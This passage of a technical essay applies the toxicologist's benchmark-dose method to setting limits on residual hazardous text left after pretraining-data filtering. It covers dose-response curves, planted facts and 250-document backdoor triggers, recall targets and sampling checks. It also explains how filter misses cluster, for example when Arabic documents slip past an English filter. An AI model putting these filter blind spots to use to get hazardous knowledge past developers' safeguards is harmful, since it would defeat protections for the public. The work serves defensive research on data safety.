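To replace that guess with a limit, a developer needs a dose-response curve and a rule for reading the limit off it. Toxicologists have the same problem when they decide how much of a chemical people can safely eat, and their standard method is the benchmark dose, the dose at which a fitted curve reaches a response chosen in advance. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the method in its *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012), as do scientists advising the European Food Safety Authority in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022).

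### What the shape of the curve implies

The limit depends mostly on the curve's shape. The table shows how much of the effect of 1,000 exposures would remain after a filter cut them to 100 or 10. The figures come from the formulas, with the logarithmic curve drawn through the planted-fact results described earlier.

| Shape | Effect left at 100 exposures | Effect left at 10 exposures | Closest published data |
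|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10% | 1% | None |
| Logarithmic rise to a plateau | 67% | 35% | Planted facts |
| Sharp minimum dose, between 100 and 250 | 0% | 0% | Planted triggers |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 32% | 10% | Label errors and corrupted tokens, with other exponents |
| Power law, exponent 2 | 1% | 0.01% | As above |

If the curve is a straight line, every exposure adds the same amount to the effect, so no dose is completely safe, but halving the residual text halves the effect. Toxicologists have traditionally assumed a straight line for cancer at low doses, partly because a single mutation could in theory start a tumour. Gaber and colleagues fitted one to their planted facts because its slope was easy to interpret, but the line was too high at zero exposures and too low at 100.

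A limit based on that line would be far too lenient. In one of their runs, the line rises about five percentage points per 100 exposures, so a developer willing to accept a five-point rise would allow 100 exposures. The logarithmic curve rises that much in less than one exposure.

A logarithmic curve explained 87% to 92% of the variation in Gaber and colleagues' results, compared with 51% to 77% for a straight line. Because the logarithmic curve is steepest near zero, the limit on residual text for any single fact is very low.

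If a curve has a sharp minimum dose, meaning that no effect appears below some number of documents, any smaller number is safe. The planted triggers come closest to this pattern, since they failed with 100 documents and worked with 250. But a steep, continuous rise between those doses would produce the same results.

Toxicologists used to set limits from the highest dose at which a study found no harm. EPA explains that this dose is not a true threshold, because it depends on which doses the experimenters tried and how many animals they used. If none of ten animals falls ill, the true rate of illness could still be as high as 31%, or 7% if none of 50 does.

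The trigger experiments have the same weakness, with only three runs per condition. Three failures out of three are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. If all 24 runs with 100 documents failed, pooling them across model sizes and corpus lengths would lower that bound to about 12%.

**Power law.** If the effect is C × dose^a, the dose that keeps it below a ceiling is

tolerable dose = (ceiling ÷ C)^(1/a)

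Lowering the ceiling tenfold requires a dose a hundred times lower if the exponent is 0.5, but only about three times lower if it is 2. Neither Rathi and Radford's power law for label errors nor the one for corrupted tokens in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* covers a few hundred surviving documents, so extending either curve that far would be a guess.

Li and colleagues' toxicity scores after correction fell and then rose as the dose grew, so the safe range has a lower limit as well as an upper one. The benchmark-dose method doesn't work for this kind of curve, because More and colleagues require a response that moves in only one direction as the dose rises. A developer could apply the method to toxicity before correction, which generally rose with the dose, but the resulting limit would be for the uncorrected model, which nobody intends to release.

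Rathi and Radford conjecture a U-shape in model size, not dose. If they are right, a limit measured on small models would be too lenient for sufficiently large ones, whatever the shape of the dose-response curve.

### Finding the tolerable dose

The developer starts by choosing a ceiling, the largest effect that would be acceptable. For outcomes that either happen or don't, toxicologists usually express it as extra risk. *Bayesian Benchmark Dose Analysis* (2014), which illustrates the method with lung tumours in mice, gives the formula:

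extra risk = (R(d) − R(0)) ÷ (1 − R(0))

R(d) is the response at dose d, and R(0) is the background response at zero dose. The formula resembles the chance-corrected score, but it subtracts the score of a model trained without text on the subject, which can be well above chance.

EPA recommends always reporting the dose that produces 10% extra risk, so that people can compare chemicals, but it leaves the ceiling to be chosen case by case. For a continuous measure such as loss, its fallback is a change equal to one standard deviation among the untreated animals. The equivalent for a language model would be the standard deviation of loss among several models trained on no target text.

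The developer then fits curves to the measurements and finds the dose at which the response reaches the ceiling. The limit is the lower end of a confidence interval around that dose, usually chosen so that the true dose has only a 5% chance of being lower. A small or noisy experiment gives a wider interval and therefore a stricter limit. Under the older method, such an experiment would have given a more lenient limit, because it is less likely to detect harm.

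Several curves can fit the same points and still differ at low doses. More and colleagues therefore average over a standard set of 16 curves and use the ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end to measure the result's uncertainty.

Finally, toxicologists divide the limit by uncertainty factors, because people may be more sensitive than laboratory animals and some people are more sensitive than others. A developer who measured a curve for medicine in a small model but wanted a limit for weapons in a large one would need similar factors, one for the change in topic and one for the change in model size. Nobody knows how big these factors should be, but if each were 10, a limit of 100 exposures would fall to one.

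No published study appears to have applied the benchmark-dose method to pretraining data. More and colleagues wrote their guidance for animal studies of chemicals in food, but they consider the method general enough to use in other fields if the response is monotonic and the effect is defined relative to the background.

In Gaber and colleagues' experiments with planted facts, models that had never seen a fact answered 34% of questions correctly, so 10% extra risk would correspond to an accuracy of about 41%. The logarithmic curve reaches 41% after about one exposure, and the lower confidence limit on the number of exposures would be lower still. This is an extrapolation, since the main experiments tested nothing between zero and 20 exposures, and EPA advises having at least one tested dose near the chosen ceiling.

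### Turning the dose into a recall

If a fact appears in E documents and the developer can tolerate T of them, the filter needs

required recall = 1 − T ÷ E

Suppose 100 exposures are tolerable. The filter then needs 99% recall for a fact that appears in 10,000 documents, but only 50% for one that appears in 200. A fact that appears in fewer than 100 documents needs no filter.

The choice of 100 matters a great deal, as the logarithmic curve shows:

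| Accepted accuracy on a planted fact | Exposures allowed | Recall needed for 10,000 documents | Recall needed for 200 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 54% | 8 | 99.92% | 96% |
| 41% | 1 | 99.99% | 99.5% |

Allowing 100 exposures means accepting an extra risk of about 62% for each fact. That may still be reasonable if the dangerous task requires many facts at once, but it would be far too lenient for a single dangerous fact.

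The most common facts require the highest recall, but they are often textbook facts that anyone can look up. A developer could therefore base the limit on less common facts that would help someone do harm. For a laboratory method that appears in 200 documents, even the strictest row of the table requires a recall of only 99.5%, compared with 99.99% for a fact that appears in 10,000.

Passing mentions count toward the limit on tolerable exposures. If 60 of the 100 tolerable exposures are passing mentions, the filter can miss only 40 of 10,000 dedicated documents, so the recall required on those documents rises from 99% to 99.6%.

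### Checking the filtered corpus

A developer also has to check that the filter met its limit. Suppose that the limit is 250 target documents in a corpus of 400 million, the number that was enough to plant a trigger. That is a share p of 0.0000625%. If the true share is p, the probability that a random sample of n documents contains none of them is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If a fraction p of the corpus is on target, the chance that a random sample of n documents contains no on-target documents falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the sample must contain about 3 ÷ p documents. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here, 3 ÷ p is 4.8 million. If the developer reads that many randomly chosen documents and finds none on target, they can say with 95% confidence that the corpus contains at most 250 on-target documents.

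To pass this test reliably, a corpus must be much cleaner than the limit. A corpus with exactly 250 target documents would fail 95% of the time, and to have a 90% chance of passing, it could contain only about nine. With a larger sample of 7.6 million documents, the developer could find one target document and still draw the same conclusion.

Reading 4.8 million documents at a minute each would take one person about 40 working years, so a language model would have to do most of the reading. If the model wrongly flagged one document in a thousand, people would have to check 4,800 false flags. If it caught only 80% of the target documents it read, the sample would have to grow to 6 million. The model should be different from the one that supplied the filter's training labels, because otherwise the model and the filter could miss the same documents.

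Testing the filter on known target documents requires far fewer of them. If 1% of the original corpus was on target, the filter could miss at most one target document in 16,000 to leave no more than 250. By the rule of three, the developer could confirm this rate if the filter caught every one of about 48,000 known target documents. But the hardest documents to catch are probably also the hardest to collect for a test.

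### When the misses cluster

Both checks measure a filter's average performance, which can hide a serious failure. For a subject made up of 100 facts, with 1,000 documents about each, a filter with 99% recall misses 1,000 documents. If these are spread evenly, each fact keeps ten exposures, and the logarithmic curve gives an accuracy of about 56% on every fact. If all 1,000 are about the same fact, the model gets that fact right 96% of the time and has no knowledge of the other 99.

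The model's average accuracy in the clustered case is about 35%, barely above the 34% background. A developer who looked only at the average would therefore prefer the filter that let one fact through completely, even though that filter has failed if the fact is the missing step in a dangerous procedure.

A filter's misses can also cluster by wording. A filter trained on scientific papers might catch every technical description of a method and miss 100 forum posts about it. The model might then explain the method in everyday language but do badly on an exam written in technical terms, so the exam would overstate how well the filter works.

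Language is probably the clearest case. Suppose a fact appears in 9,900 English documents and 100 Arabic ones, and an English filter catches all the English documents and none of the Arabic ones. Its recall is 99%, and the 100 documents left meet the earlier limit of 100 exposures. By Gaber and colleagues' estimates of transfer between the two languages, those Arabic documents would affect the model's English answers about as much as one to six English documents. The model would show almost no knowledge of the fact on an English test, but it might answer the same questions well in Arabic.

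Training choices can change how much a model learns from text in another language. Gaber and colleagues also tried replacing each Arabic word with an English equivalent from a dictionary before training, so that the two languages shared tokens. In the small model, an exposure in the other language then counted for 12.6% of a normal one, up from 0.9%. A developer who used this method to improve a model's knowledge across languages would also make foreign-language residual text more harmful.

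A limit should therefore apply to the worst-covered group of documents rather than to the whole subject. The developer would measure recall separately for each important fact, writing style and language. Showing 99% recall for one group takes a test on about 300 known target documents in which the filter misses none. Covering 20 languages in four styles would take 24,000 documents.

### Weaknesses of the curves so far

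The published curves are not yet good enough to set a safe residual level. The filtering experiments on weapons-related biology had no control models trained on a corpus without any target text, so the background response is unknown.

The choice of background can decide whether a filter passes. The model that O'Brien and colleagues trained with the blocklist in both stages scored 35.4% on the 868 harder biology questions. If the background is the 25% expected from guessing, the model's extra risk is 14%, above EPA's 10% reference level. If the background is 34%, the score a larger model got from the answer options alone, the extra risk is only 2%.

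When scores are close to chance, a curve is also harder to see. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the full set of biology questions, and used the rest of their compute for filtering experiments. Any differences between their filters had to show up between chance and about 50%, a narrow range in which a few points of noise can hide a real effect.

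The curves also have so few points that several shapes fit about equally well, and these shapes can imply very different limits. Gaber and colleagues' main experiments used four exposure counts, and the trigger experiments used three document counts. When Gaber and colleagues replaced their straight line with a logarithmic curve, the estimated value of a foreign-language exposure in their larger model fell from 5.9% to 0.09%. The logarithmic curve fitted better, but they trusted its estimate less because its parameters could compensate for one another.

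Most experiments train only one model per condition. Asking that model thousands of questions doesn't make up for this, because its answers all depend on the same training run. Toxicologists face the same problem in studies of birth defects, where pups from the same litter tend to resemble one another. The studies that the EPA cites to compare benchmark doses with the older method used about 20 litters per dose, while most filtering experiments have the equivalent of one.

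With small models, it would be practical to do enough runs for a proper confidence interval. Each of Gaber and colleagues' 360-million-parameter runs took about 24 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Twenty runs at each of eight exposure counts would take about 3,800 GPU hours, less than a third of what one of their 7-billion-parameter runs needed. A few larger runs could then test whether the limit changes with model size.

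The reliance on proxy subjects is harder to fix, because a developer can't safely publish a dose-response curve for real weapons knowledge. Researchers could instead measure benchmark doses for several harmless subjects, such as medicine, tax law and an obscure programming language. If the doses differed by a factor of three, a developer might divide the limit for a new subject by at least three, but if they differed by a factor of a thousand, a curve from one subject would be little help in setting a limit for another.
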